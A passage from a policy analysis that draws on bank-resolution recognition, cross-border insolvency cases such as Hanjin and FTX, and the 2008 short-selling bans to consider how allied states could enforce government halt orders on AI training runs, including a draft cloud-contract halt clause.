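Supporters of extradition can reply that its value lies in deterrence. An engineer who expects years of court hearings and perhaps a long American prison sentence may obey the order, in which case the slowness of the procedure hardly matters. This argument has considerable force. Meng spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver without being convicted of anything, and an engineer facing American charges could not safely change planes in any country where the same conduct is a crime. Most staff at large AI companies also want to keep working in the industry and visiting the United States, so the threat probably would deter them.

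The threat of extradition is weaker for the people most likely to defy an order. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. The authorities would know the engineer's identity and address, so her doubt would be about whether Canada would surrender her. A competent lawyer in Tokyo or Paris could quickly tell a client that defying an American halt order does not appear to be a crime there. A founder who thinks the model is worth billions, or that the order is unlawful, may accept the remaining risk.

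Before any emergency, allies could strengthen the deterrent by making it a crime to defy a halt order, with a maximum sentence of more than a year. Extradition requests would then pass the dual criminality test more easily, and allies could also prosecute offenders at home. Canada, for example, could arrest and try the engineer in Toronto without an extradition request from Washington.

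## How countries recognise each other's bank resolutions

Bank regulators also have to act within hours on a business spread over many countries. When a large bank fails, its home authorities take it over and restructure it outside ordinary bankruptcy, a procedure called resolution. They usually do this over a weekend, while markets are closed. But some of the bank's assets are abroad and foreign law governs many of its contracts, and a New York judge, for example, has no general duty to respect a Dutch regulator's decision. Since the 2008 crisis, governments have worked out ways to give such decisions effect abroad despite the public-law rule.

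### Statutes and contract clauses

Foreign trading partners can make a resolution fail by ending their contracts with the bank. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had roughly 900,000 derivatives, contracts whose value depends on a price or interest rate. Its trading partners ended most of them within weeks. Regulators therefore want a stay, a short freeze on the right to end contracts.

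Foreign creditors can also resist a bail-in, in which the authorities cut a failing bank's debts or turn them into shares so that investors rather than taxpayers bear the loss. A holder of a bond governed by New York law might sue in New York for the full amount.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 and other financial centres, proposed that countries either pass statutes recognising foreign resolutions or make banks write recognition into their contracts. The FSB's *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015) treat statutes as the goal but describe contract clauses as critical until enough countries have passed such statutes. Schwarcz (2014), a law professor who commented on the draft, also argued that statutes work better, since they bind people who would never have agreed to a clause.

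### The British and EU statutes

Section 89H of Britain's Banking Act, headed *Recognition of third-country resolution actions*, applies when someone notifies the Bank of England of a foreign resolution. The Bank must then recognise the action, refuse to, or recognise part of it, and the Treasury must approve the decision. They may refuse only on listed grounds:

- recognition would harm UK financial stability;
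- Britain needs to act itself on the failing bank's UK branch;
- creditors in Britain would get worse treatment than similar creditors in the home country;
- recognition would have a material cost for the public finances;
- recognition would breach the Human Rights Act.

Under the next section of the *Banking Act 2009*, a recognised action has the same legal effect in Britain as if someone with the proper authority had taken it under British law, so the creditor cannot object that it is only a foreign order.

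The action must also be "broadly comparable" in its aims and expected results to something Britain could do to one of its own banks. Since December 2022 the Bank has had no duty to decide whether to recognise actions concerning people or firms under Russia sanctions, according to Better Regulation's *Disapplication of Banking Act 2009 requirement to recognise third-country resolution actions* (2022).

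The EU's version is Article 94 of *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive. If a foreign bank has significant operations in two or more member states, a college of their resolution authorities tries to decide jointly whether to recognise the resolution. If the college cannot agree, each authority decides for itself. The grounds for refusal in Article 95 are almost the same as Britain's, except that the last ground covers any conflict with national law. Member states must also let their authorities cancel contractual termination rights that arise only because of the foreign resolution.

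Neither text sets a deadline for the decision. In *Recognition of foreign bank resolution actions*, Guo (2020) calls the EU provisions advanced but too simple because they do not say, for example, whether a foreign official can appear for the failed bank or obtain a general freeze on claims. Guo also finds gaps in the United States, where the bankruptcy chapter on foreign cases does not apply to foreign banks with American branches.

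### Recognition by contract

Article 55 of the EU directive requires banks to put a clause in most debts governed by non-EU law in which the creditor accepts that an EU authority may reduce the debt or convert it into shares, which is known as bail-in. According to Mondaq's *BRRD Contractual Recognition of Bail-in and Resolution Stays*, the idea is that creditors who agreed to this in advance are less likely to challenge it successfully.

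If a contract lacks the clause, the authority can still bail in the debt, but a foreign court may refuse to recognise the bail-in. Article 55, *Contractual recognition of bail-in*, gives banks a reason to insist on the clause, because debts without it do not count towards the loss-absorbing debt that banks must hold. If including the clause is legally or otherwise impracticable, the bank can notify the authority, and the duty to include it is then suspended unless and until the authority rejects the bank's reasons.

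Regulators handled stays through the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that publishes the standard derivatives contract. ISDA's *Recovery and Resolution InfoHub* (2023) records that authorities in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and the United States asked it in November 2013 to change that contract. In 2014 ISDA produced a protocol, a document that a firm signs once to amend its contracts with every other signatory, and in 2015 it produced a broader version. Each signatory accepts stays imposed by the others' home countries, whatever law governs the contract.

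Twenty-one large banks had signed when ISDA (2015) launched the new version, and ISDA counted 400 parties in November 2024. Investment funds were much less willing, because signing meant giving up a right to end their contracts with a failing bank. ISDA wrote separate country modules for the funds, tied to regulations that required banks to get the funds' consent.

*Requirements for Qualified Financial Contracts of Global Systemically Important Banking Organizations* (2017), in the US government's online code of regulations, eCFR, requires the largest banks' derivatives and similar contracts to state that American limits on termination apply as if the contract were under US law. If a bank signed any new contract with a customer on or after 1 January 2019, its existing covered contracts with that customer also had to comply. A customer that refused the new terms could keep its old contracts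 but could not do further business of that type with the bank. The last compliance date was 1 January 2020, more than six years after the regulators first approached ISDA.

### The stay from Friday to Monday

Suppose a Dutch bank fails on a Friday and a New York fund has an interest-rate contract with it. The fund has agreed to respect EU stays. The basic EU stay lasts from publication of the resolution notice until midnight at the end of the next business day, in the resolution authority's time zone.

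| Amsterdam time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 20:00 | The Dutch authority publishes its notice, and the fund can no longer terminate because of the resolution |
| Saturday and Sunday | Officials value the bank, look for a buyer and decide which contracts to transfer |
| Monday morning | Markets open, and the bank or its buyer makes the payments due that day |
| Monday, 24:00 | The stay ends, 76 hours after it began |

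If the authority has transferred the contract to a sound bank, the fund can terminate only if the new bank later defaults. If the authority has left the contract with the failed bank and not bailed it in, the fund can terminate once the stay expires. Officials can also let the fund terminate earlier by telling it that they will neither transfer the contract nor bail it in.

The fund loses little in the meantime, because the stay applies only if payments and deliveries of collateral continue. *Directive 2014/59/EU* exempts central banks and the main clearing and payment systems. A fund that must wait three days, mostly over a weekend, has less reason to contest the stay than one facing the open-ended freeze common in bankruptcy.

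### Novo Banco in the English courts

On 3 August 2014 Portugal's central bank moved the healthy part of Banco Espírito Santo to a new bank, Novo Banco. A month earlier Oak Finance had lent the old bank about $835 million under a contract governed by English law. At first the loan seemed to have moved to Novo Banco, which could repay it. On 22 December the central bank decided that the loan had never moved, because Portuguese law forbade transferring debts owed to holders of more than 2 per cent of the failed bank's shares.

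Goldman Sachs and other investors, who had taken over Oak's rights, sued Novo Banco in London. They won before the first judge but lost on appeal, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld the appeal ruling in *Goldman Sachs International v Novo Banco SA* (2018). The judges said that EU law required a single process under the law of the bank's home country, so an English court could not accept the August transfer while ignoring the December correction. English courts had to follow the correction unless a Portuguese court set it aside, and the investors had to challenge it in Portugal.

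Under an equivalent rule for halt orders, the developer would have to challenge an order in the courts of the state that issued it. The rule would also cover changes to the order, so if Washington narrowed a halt, the Dutch and Japanese sites would no longer be bound by the earlier version.

However, the ruling rested on EU directives that bound both countries. Britain has since left the EU, and a new Portuguese resolution would go through section 89H, which allows refusal on certain grounds.

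### The weekends of March 2023

California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of Friday 10 March 2023, late afternoon in London. Its British arm, SVB UK, was a separate company with about £6.7 billion of deposits. That night the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency. By 7 am on Monday, a little over 60 hours after the American closure, it had instead used its resolution powers to sell the company to HSBC for £1.

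Because SVB UK was a British company, the Bank of England used British law and had no foreign action to recognise. Canada's banking regulator took control of the Canadian branch on the Sunday, and Germany's froze the German branch on the Monday. So the closest thing in banking to a simultaneous halt came from several governments using their own powers. Those governments already had the necessary laws and supervised the businesses concerned. No ally yet has such laws and supervision for AI developers.

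Credit Suisse failed the following weekend. The Swiss central bank's offer to lend it up to CHF 50 billion had been announced early on Thursday 16 March. On the evening of Sunday 19 March, the government announced that UBS would buy Credit Suisse for CHF 3 billion. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in further loans, and the state promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses.

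The Swiss regulator, FINMA, also wiped out about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds, which pay high interest because investors can lose everything if the bank gets into trouble. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders, still received the CHF 3 billion. The next day the EU's banking authorities and the Bank of England each announced that they would make shareholders take losses first.

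Switzerland had prepared a resolution plan for Credit Suisse with foreign regulators, and the Financial Stability Board later concluded that Switzerland could have carried it out. The Swiss government instead chose an emergency decree and a takeover, so foreign regulators had to approve a merger rather than recognise a resolution. The years of joint preparation for a cross-border bail-in went untested.

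About 3,000 bondholders and other claimants went to the Swiss courts. On 14 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had acted unlawfully. The bonds' terms allowed a write-down only in defined circumstances. The judges found that these had not arisen, because the bank still met its capital requirements and the state had supplied cash rather than capital. They also held that the emergency decree was not a sufficient legal basis for taking so much property. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court. The ruling did not itself restore the bonds, and the lower court put about 360 related cases on hold until the decision became final.

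This is somewhat reassuring for ministers planning a halt, because the takeover went ahead while the bondholders waited two and a half years for a first ruling. But an ally that stops a training run under a decree drafted overnight could face a similar and possibly expensive claim from the developer, and its finance ministry would probably raise that risk before anyone signed.

### What regulators prepare in advance

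For each of the largest banks, the home authority and the main foreign regulators form a crisis management group. They agree a resolution plan covering who would act, which subsidiaries must keep running and what information each authority would need. They also sign a cooperation agreement. FSB guidance from 2015 covers countries that have no regulator in the group but where the bank matters to the local economy.

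Guo points out that the standards and cooperation agreements are non-binding, and argues that regulators tend to protect their own financial systems first. But because officials meet, they know whom to call and have already argued about the awkward points. The SVB weekend suggests that this preparation matters less than having a domestic power to act, though without it officials would spend the first hours of a crisis weekend finding each other.

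### Which parts would work for AI

The recognition statute is the part of bank resolution that would transfer best to AI halt orders. An ally could pass a law requiring a minister to recognise a halt order from a listed country within, for example, six hours, unless one of a few grounds for refusal applied. The minister would no longer have to build an independent case for closing the site, which is the slowest step in a matching order. But if the ally copied Britain's test of comparability, it would first need a halt power of its own, and the British government has so far resisted creating one.

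The grounds for refusing to recognise a foreign bank resolution would need rewriting for AI halt orders. Instead of harm to financial stability, a state could cite harm to hospitals or power grids that depend on the same machines. The rule on equal treatment of creditors could protect users instead, so that an ally would not have to enforce an order that shut out its citizens while Americans kept access. The June directive against Anthropic would have failed that test. The ground of fiscal cost would depend on who compensates the data centre, and the issuing state could remove it by promising to pay.

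The stay is a poorer fit because it keeps contracts running, while a halt order interrupts them. Its short, fixed length would still be useful. A provider might accept a 72-hour pause on trust where it would resist an indefinite one, and the ally's officials could use the time to examine the evidence. However, they would not have the quiet weekend that bank authorities get when markets close, because training runs continue through weekends.

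Governments could easily copy crisis groups without a treaty. For each large developer, the state that would issue a halt order and the countries hosting the developer's sites could keep a list of buildings, operators, network connections and duty officers, and rehearse a shutdown once a year. Small countries with large data centres would need to be members even if they had no AI industry.

Regulators' leverage over banks is much harder to reproduce for AI. Banks need licences, and they accepted the clauses because the authorities that issue those licences asked them to. No government licenses frontier AI developers in this way, and an AI developer can move work to another provider more easily than a bank can give up access to New York. An ally's interests also differ between the two cases. Creditors in Britain often gain from the orderly rescue of a foreign bank, while a Dutch data centre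 that obeys an American halt order loses a customer for a while.

### A draft clause for cloud contracts

Even so, the contract route could help with the problem facing the English cloud company, which is willing to stop the run but fears that the developer will sue. The EU's rules on bail-in terms, in *Contractual recognition and conversion powers*, are a useful model. The creditor must acknowledge the power, accept a description of it, agree to be bound by its effects and agree that no other understanding overrides the term. A cloud version in plain words might read:

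> The customer accepts that the authorities listed in the schedule may order a halt to computing under this contract, wherever the machines are and whatever law governs the contract. The provider will confirm through the contact in the schedule that a halt order is genuine. Within one hour of doing so, it will stop the work the order covers and disconnect the machines doing that work from outside networks. During the halt, the provider will keep the customer's data, including model weights, sealed, and will not delete, copy or release them unless a court with authority over the machines orders it to. The halt ends after 72 hours unless an authority of the country where the machines are confirms it, or sooner if the authority that gave the order withdraws it. The provider is not liable to the customer for following the order in good faith. The customer will pay for storage during the halt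 but not for computing. The customer may challenge the order in the courts of the country that gave it, but will not ask any other court to restart the work during the first 72 hours. The provider will put these terms in its contracts with subcontractors. These terms override anything else in this contract.

With this clause, the English company could stop the Dutch and Japanese sites within an hour or two of the American order, compared with the 14 and 18 hours estimated earlier for matching orders. The 72-hour limit leaves the final decision with the Dutch and Japanese governments. Confirming the order matters because forging one would be an easy way to sabotage a rival.

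The clause gives the issuing state no right to sue, because such a claim could fail under the public-law rule. A provider that relies on its own contract as a defence is in a much stronger position, because English courts generally uphold terms between large companies that excuse one of them from performing.

Nobody in the contract can be counted on to make a reluctant provider stop, because the customer doesn't want to and the issuing state can't. A regulator in the provider's home country would have to require the clause and punish providers that ignored it. Parliament could make this possible by extending Britain's data centre rules, the EU by amending the AI Act, and the United States by passing a new statute for its own cloud companies. Allies might later agree by treaty to impose the same duty. For old contracts, regulators could also copy the American method and require a developer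 that rents more computing to bring its existing agreements into line.

Voluntary adoption would probably be low. A provider that added the clause alone would risk losing its largest customers to competitors without it. Funds were similarly reluctant to sign the stay protocol before regulators acted. Governments could start by refusing to buy cloud services from companies that rent out large clusters without the clause.

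The clause would leave several gaps. A developer that owns its data centres has no provider to stop it, and some of the largest cloud companies also train their own models. A provider that rents out whole machines may be unable to tell one job from another, and would then have to switch off everything. A blocking statute could forbid the provider to obey, and the local courts would apply that statute whatever the contract said. The clause also does nothing about weights that the developer copied to another company's servers before the order arrived.

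## How a bankruptcy freeze crosses borders

Most companies have no resolution authority to rescue them over a weekend, so when one fails, a court freezes the claims against it while a trustee or the company's own managers work out who gets paid. Creditors and assets are often abroad, so judges have had to decide whether to enforce a freeze that started in another country. Many now enforce one within days, though they wouldn't enforce that country's fines or taxes.

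### The automatic stay

In the United States, the freeze begins as soon as a company files for bankruptcy, before a judge has read the papers. This automatic stay bars creditors from suing the company, seizing its property or enforcing a lien (a claim on particular property as security for a debt). It covers the company's property "wherever located and by whomever held", so American courts treat the stay as worldwide.

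An American judge can't send marshals to a warehouse in Rotterdam, but can fine a creditor for contempt of court if it empties the warehouse and has offices, money or customers in the United States. In 1987 a New York bankruptcy judge enforced the freeze against a fuel supplier that had arrested an American shipping line's vessels in Hong Kong and Singapore. International banks generally obey because they nearly always have assets or business in New York. A local supplier with no American business can ignore the freeze unless a court in its own country intervenes.

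Despite the stay, governments may keep using their police and regulatory powers against a bankrupt company, but they may not collect money judgments from it. A developer therefore couldn't escape a US halt order by filing for bankruptcy, though filing would probably stop officials from collecting daily fines.

### The Model Law, step by step

In 1997 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency. It is a template that each legislature can copy into its own statutes, with changes if it likes. According to UNCITRAL, the aim is to help courts cooperate, and each country keeps its own insolvency law. A case runs roughly as follows:

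1. The home court appoints someone to act for the failed company. This foreign representative applies directly to a court in another country, with a certified copy of the home court's order. The second court may presume that the papers are authentic.
2. While the application is pending, the judge can grant urgent provisional relief, such as a ban on seizures.
3. The judge decides where the company has its centre of main interests, roughly the place from which it is really run. The law presumes that this is the registered office unless someone proves otherwise.
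4. If the home case is in that place, the judge recognises it as a foreign main proceeding. If the company has only a lasting place of business there, the case is non-main.
5. Recognition of a main proceeding automatically stops lawsuits and seizures, and also the company's own power to dispose of assets. In a non-main case the judge chooses what protection to give.
6. The two courts can communicate directly, without going through their foreign ministries, to coordinate hearings and sales.

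Provisional relief matters because full recognition is slow. American courts must normally give creditors 21 days' notice before the recognition hearing.

A judge may refuse any of this if it would be "manifestly contrary to the public policy" of the judge's own country. American courts limit the exception to fundamental matters, such as an unfair procedure abroad. But Atkins and Bretag (2026), two insolvency lawyers, point out that Japan, Canada, Singapore and others left out the word "manifestly", which gives their judges more room to refuse. They also find that courts disagree about which date to use when locating a company's centre of main interests. British judges use the date the foreign case began, American judges the date someone applied for recognition, and Australian judges the date of the hearing. A company can exploit these differences by moving.

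### Who has adopted it

In the spring of 2026, UNCITRAL listed 62 states that had adopted its model law on cross-border insolvency. Its September table adds Armenia, bringing the total to 63 (UNCITRAL, 2026). Seventeen of them are African countries that adopted the law together in 2015 through a shared business-law treaty. The United States took eight years to adopt it, and Britain took nine.

China, India, Russia, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands have not adopted the UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency. Among the allies in the invented case, Japan, Canada and Britain have adopted it and only the Netherlands has not. Adoption doesn't guarantee help. South Africa passed its version in 2000 but applies it only to countries its justice minister has designated, and Atkins and Bretag report that no minister has yet designated any.

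EU countries need the Model Law less among themselves. Under the EU Insolvency Regulation, which covers every member state except Denmark, a judgment opening insolvency proceedings in one country takes effect in the others as soon as it does at home, without anyone applying for recognition. In 2004 an Irish court and an Italian court both claimed the main insolvency case of Eurofood, an Irish subsidiary of the Italian dairy group Parmalat. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that the first court to open proceedings prevails and that courts elsewhere may not re-examine its jurisdiction. The regulation still has a public-policy exception, and it lets a secured lender enforce its rights over assets in another member state despite the freeze. It would be difficult to extend this much trust to countries outside the EU without a common court to settle such disputes.

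### Hanjin's ships

Hanjin, South Korea's largest container shipping line, filed for court protection in Seoul on 31 August 2016, and the court froze creditors' claims the same day. Hanjin owed money to fuel suppliers, tugboat companies and ports around the world. In many countries an unpaid supplier can have a ship arrested, meaning a court holds it until the debt is paid or the ship is sold. Captains therefore waited offshore. The Korea Times' *Hanjin fallout causes shipping chaos* (2016) reported that 45 of the 98 vessels Hanjin ran itself were stranded by 2 September. gCaptain, a shipping news site, later reported about 85 ships at 50 ports in 26 countries.

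Hanjin needed a separate order in each country where its ships might call, and Los Angeles Times (2016) reported on 5 September that the company would apply for orders in 43 countries.

| Country | Date of order | Days after the Seoul filing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5 September | 5 | Recognition and a general stay |
| Britain | 6 September | 6 | Recognition and a stay |
| United States | 6 September | 6 | Ships safe from arrest on entering port, but not free to leave |
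| United States | 9 September | 9 | Ships free to unload and leave |
| Singapore | 9 September | 9 | Interim stay |

The Japanese date comes from Mondaq (2016). The Singapore court still described the Japanese case as pending on 9 September.

The first American order failed to bring in Hanjin's ships, 13 of which were then outside American waters with cargo for the United States and Canada. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey's *Decision and Order with Respect to Motion of Maritime Lienholders for Reconsideration* (2016) records that none of Hanjin's cargo ships entered port in the next three days and that one turned round. Judge John Sherwood then let the ships leave after unloading. The suppliers objected that they would lose liens that were stronger in the United States than in Korea. Sherwood replied that those liens could be enforced only once a ship entered American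 waters, by which time the Korean freeze already applied. He made an exception for the *Hanjin Montevideo*, which creditors had arrested before the American case began.

A cloud company facing a halt order would be in a similar position to those captains if an ally protected it from American fines but not from its customer's lawsuit. It would probably do nothing until it had both protections.

Singapore acted fastest once Hanjin asked, although it didn't adopt the Model Law until 2017. In *Re Taisoo Suk (as foreign representative of Hanjin Shipping Co Ltd)* (Abdullah, 2016), the judge heard the application on the afternoon Hanjin made it and granted a temporary stay under the court's general powers. Lawyers for ship creditors and the port attended but had no instructions from their clients. The judge excluded the *Hanjin Rome*, which was already under arrest, from the order and planned a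 full hearing later. The American court had taken four days, including a holiday weekend, and had given less protection.

So the Model Law may matter less for speed than for certainty. Hanjin's lawyers knew that American and British judges were directed by statute to help, but in October the law firm Clyde & Co (2016) still couldn't tell whether Hong Kong would. gCaptain reported that about ten ships were waiting off China at one point.

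The freeze also couldn't force port operators to work for Hanjin. They wanted payment in advance, and by 9 September the company had arranged enough money to unload only four of the 13 ships. The Seoul court declared Hanjin bankrupt the following February.

### Delaware and the Bahamas

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas. On 10 November 2022, at the request of the country's securities regulator, a Bahamian court appointed a provisional liquidator for FTX's local company, FTX Digital Markets. The next day the parent company and about a hundred affiliates filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, which triggered the automatic stay. On 12 November the Bahamian regulator had digital assets moved into wallets it controlled. The regulator said it was protecting the assets, but FTX's new American managers said the transfer broke the stay.

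The Bahamas is not on UNCITRAL's list, but its liquidators could still apply for recognition under the American version of the Model Law, and they did so in New York. The case soon moved to Delaware. The two sides signed a cooperation agreement on 6 January 2023, 56 days after the Delaware filing, and the Delaware court recognised the Bahamian case in February. In March the American side sued the Bahamian company over who owned the exchange's assets. The two sides announced a settlement in December 2023, 403 days after the Delaware filing, which let customers of the main exchange choose to be paid through either case.

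Anyone with the right passwords can move model weights in minutes, as with cryptocurrency. If Dutch officials took a copy of the weights for safekeeping, Washington might see that as a breach of the halt order. Allies would need to decide before an emergency who may hold the weights, because the two sets of officials in the FTX bankruptcy took eight weeks to agree even on how to cooperate.

### When courts refuse

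Courts have also refused to help, even in countries that adopted the Model Law. In *In re Gold & Honey* (2009), an Israeli bank had asked a court in Israel to appoint receivers over a company's assets. The company then filed for bankruptcy in New York, but the bank continued its case and the Israeli court appointed the receivers. When they asked the New York court for recognition, the judge refused because he considered it manifestly contrary to US public policy to reward a breach of the American stay. He also found that the receivership served one lender rather than the creditors as a group.

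In *Rubin v Eurofinance* (2012), the UK Supreme Court refused a different request, which was to enforce a New York bankruptcy court's judgment ordering Eurofinance and others to pay about $10 million over a failed sales promotion. The defendants had taken no part in that claim. The Court of Appeal had enforced the judgment, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. Under English common law, a foreign judgment binds only a defendant who was present in the foreign country or accepted the court's authority, and the judges declined to make an exception for bankruptcy. The Model Law gave no basis for enforcement because it doesn't expressly cover such judgments.

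In 2018 UNCITRAL adopted a separate model law on insolvency-related judgments, with its own list of grounds for refusing recognition. Countries have been slow to adopt it. IWIRC's *7 July 2026 Article on Model Law Adoption* (2026), from an association of insolvency professionals, reports that Singapore has accepted a recommendation to adopt both this law and a third model law, on corporate groups, and would be the first country to do so.

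Under an older English rule, a foreign bankruptcy can't cancel a debt under a contract governed by English law unless the creditor took part in the bankruptcy. The Court of Appeal laid down the rule in *Antony Gibbs & Sons v La Société Industrielle et Commerciale des Métaux* (1890), after a French company that had agreed to buy copper went into liquidation in France. In 2018 the same court refused to grant a permanent stay on creditors' claims to an Azerbaijani bank that had restructured its debts at home, because the stay would have got round the rule. English judges will pause such a claim during a foreign bankruptcy, but they won't cancel it. Even if a British statute extended similar recognition to halt orders, the developer might still be able to sue the English cloud company once the halt ended, unless the statute or the contract ruled that out.

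### Why states gave up control

Judges have been willing to send their own citizens to a foreign bankruptcy court partly because the claims are private. A tugboat company that had to file its claim in Seoul rather than New Jersey lost a bargaining advantage, but the Korean government wasn't giving it orders. Even the Model Law lets countries exclude a foreign state's tax claims. The private nature of the claims can't justify deferring to a halt order, which is a government command and falls under the public-law rule.

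The reciprocity behind cross-border bankruptcy rules carries over only in part to AI halt orders. Most trading countries are sometimes home to the failed company and sometimes to its creditors, so each gains from a system that respects the court in the company's home country. The leading AI developers are concentrated in a few countries, so the Netherlands would receive many more halt orders than it issued. The United States could still offer to enforce Dutch orders against data centres in Virginia, which would be of some use because European developers often rent computing from American companies.

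Judge Sherwood was probably persuaded most by the fact that the freeze preserved value for Americans too. Cargo owners, port operators and warehouses told him what the stranded ships were costing them, and an estimated $14 billion of goods was stuck on Hanjin's ships worldwide, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Hanjin Wins U.S. Bankruptcy Shield, Allowing Cargo Off Ships*. The benefit of an AI halt order is harder to show in court because it consists of preventing a disaster, though that may be worth far more than the lost computing time.

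A bankrupt company usually sends its own lawyers to ask for the freeze, as Hanjin did, whereas a defiant developer would oppose the halt.

Washington might be able to use bankruptcy itself to stop a run. If an American court put a trustee in control of the developer, the trustee could instruct the Dutch and Japanese sites, as their customer, to stop. This might work if the developer were really insolvent, but foreign judges would probably refuse to recognise the bankruptcy if officials had engineered it. Dutch courts refused to recognise the 2006 bankruptcy of the Russian oil company Yukos because they found that the Russian authorities had used enormous tax demands to bring it about. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that refusal in 2019.

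### What a halt law could copy

Hanjin's lawyers had to prepare applications for dozens of legal systems. Allies could instead agree on a standard form for halt orders, perhaps a page long, and translate it in advance. The form would name the official issuing the order, its legal basis, the developer, the buildings and the activity to stop. It would also give an expiry time and a telephone number for checking that the order is genuine.

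The ally's court or minister could presume that such a form is authentic and that the official had the power to issue it, as judges do with a foreign representative's papers. Presuming that the danger is real requires more trust, so that presumption should last no longer than the 72-hour pause in the draft cloud clause, and the developer should be able to rebut it.

Justice Abdullah's procedure is a good model for interim relief. A duty judge could hear the request within hours, notify the operator and developer, and make a temporary order even if their lawyers weren't ready. The full hearing would follow within days. A mistaken order would do less harm than in many bankruptcies, because the developer could usually resume the run from its saved weights.

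The public policy exception should keep the word "manifestly". At a UNCITRAL meeting in Vienna in December 2025, delegates from developing countries wanted to distinguish public policy in the legal sense from the policies a government favours, as Atkins and Bretag report. An ally could then refuse an order that gave the developer no chance to challenge it anywhere, but not one that merely hurt the ally's own AI industry.

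## Short-selling bans and central bank action in 2008

Hanjin's lawyers had to win protection for its ships one court at a time. In the 2008 financial crisis, securities regulators moved faster by issuing matching orders under their own laws. Between Friday 19 and Monday 22 September, 13 countries restricted short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Lehman Brothers had gone bankrupt on 15 September, bank shares were falling, and regulators feared that short sellers were making the panic worse.

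### Four days in September

Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), acted first. On Thursday 18 September its board agreed to ban anyone from creating or increasing a net short position, meaning an overall bet on a falling price, in a listed British bank or insurer. According to the FSA's *UK's Financial Services Authority Statement On Short Positions In Financial Stocks* (2008), the ban began at midnight. The FSA imposed it by adding a clause to its code of conduct that treated such trades as market abuse, which required no new statute.

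The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had its own ban in place before the New York market opened on Friday, at most fourteen and a half hours later. The SEC (2008) announced that it was acting "in concert" with the FSA and banned short selling in the shares of 799 financial companies. It used section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which lets it issue emergency orders without the usual notice and consultation.

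Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, collected the dates of short-selling bans across 30 countries. Twenty imposed a ban, and ten, including Sweden, Singapore and Hong Kong, did not.

| Ban began (2008) | Countries | Ended by late June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Britain, United States, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland, Luxembourg | US and Canada on 8 October; Britain and Switzerland on 16 January |
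| 20 to 22 September | Germany, Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, Netherlands, Portugal | Australia on 25 May; Italy and the Netherlands on 1 June |
| 24 September to 10 October | Spain, South Korea, Norway, Greece | Greece on 1 June |
| 13 to 30 October | Denmark, Austria, Japan | None |

The bans differed in which types of short sale and which shares they applied to. In a covered short sale the seller has borrowed the shares, while in a naked one the seller has not borrowed them in time to deliver. The United States banned both from the start. Some countries banned only naked sales, as the Netherlands did for two weeks before banning covered sales too. Most bans applied only to financial shares, but Australia, Japan, South Korea and Spain included every listed company, and Italy did so from 10 October.

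Even the definition of a financial company varied between countries. On 1 October the bans covered 776 American, 33 British and four Irish shares in the study. The SEC had let the stock exchanges choose the companies, and the New York exchange soon added firms such as General Motors, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *The FSA's Ban on Short-Selling* (2008).

The same article suggests that the bans spread so quickly because regulators in Australia and Asia acted largely to keep out overseas short sellers, and much less because their own markets needed a ban. Each new ban gave the remaining countries another reason to join. An AI halt could spread in a similar way if allies feared that a developer shut out of one country would rent machines in theirs, though some governments might welcome the business.

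Countries did not coordinate when they ended their short-selling bans. The SEC extended its order until the third business day after Congress passed the bank rescue law, so the American ban lasted 19 days. The FSA kept its ban for almost four months. Twelve countries still had at least part of their bans in place in late June 2009.

### What the bans achieved

The uneven dates let researchers measure the effects of the bans. Beber and Pagano followed 16,491 shares from January 2008 to June 2009. They compared each share's trading before, during and, where possible, after a ban with that of shares no ban covered at the time. In the 12 countries that restricted only financial shares, they could also compare banks with other companies on the same stock exchange on the same day, which removed most of the effect of the crisis.

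They first looked at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the price at which they will sell it. A wide spread makes trading expensive. In the broadest comparison, covered bans widened the spread by 1.98 percentage points and naked bans by 1.28, against an average spread of 4.05 per cent. In the stricter same-day comparison, the increases were only 0.46 and 0.23 points, so the larger figures probably include some effects of the general crisis. The effect was greatest for small companies' shares. Rules that only required short sellers to disclose their positions, which many countries introduced around the same time, were associated with narrower spreads.

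The bans also failed to support share prices, which had been their main purpose. Outside the United States, restricted shares did no better than unrestricted ones, and in one test they did worse under bans on naked short-selling. American financial shares rose relative to others, but the US government was announcing its bank rescue at the same time, so the study cannot show that the ban caused the rise.

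Regulators might have imposed bans just when trading was about to dry up anyway. Beber and Pagano tried to correct for this by using earlier measures of stress in each country's banks to predict which governments would act, and still found wider spreads. The correction is less convincing for prices, because the stress measures fit the price data less well. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had promised that the ban would "restore equilibrium to markets", but he reached a similar view without the study, telling Reuters on 31 December that "on balance the commission would not do it again".

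Twenty regulators had therefore copied a measure that economists already had reasons to doubt, and none had time to test it. They copied it quickly because they all accepted that short sellers were the problem and argued only about details. An ally that mirrors a halt order within a few hours would likewise accept the issuing state's judgment of the danger along with its response. A halt has a more direct effect than a trading ban, since a machine without power stops computing, but the ally could still be wrong about whether the training run was dangerous. That strengthens the case for a short time limit, like the 72 hours in the draft cloud clause.

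### Dollar lines and the joint rate cut

Central banks coordinated more closely than the securities regulators, and they had started earlier. European banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, and by late 2007 they were struggling to renew those loans. The European Central Bank (ECB) could not create dollars. On 12 December 2007 the Federal Reserve announced swap lines to supply up to $20 billion to the ECB and $4 billion to the Swiss National Bank.

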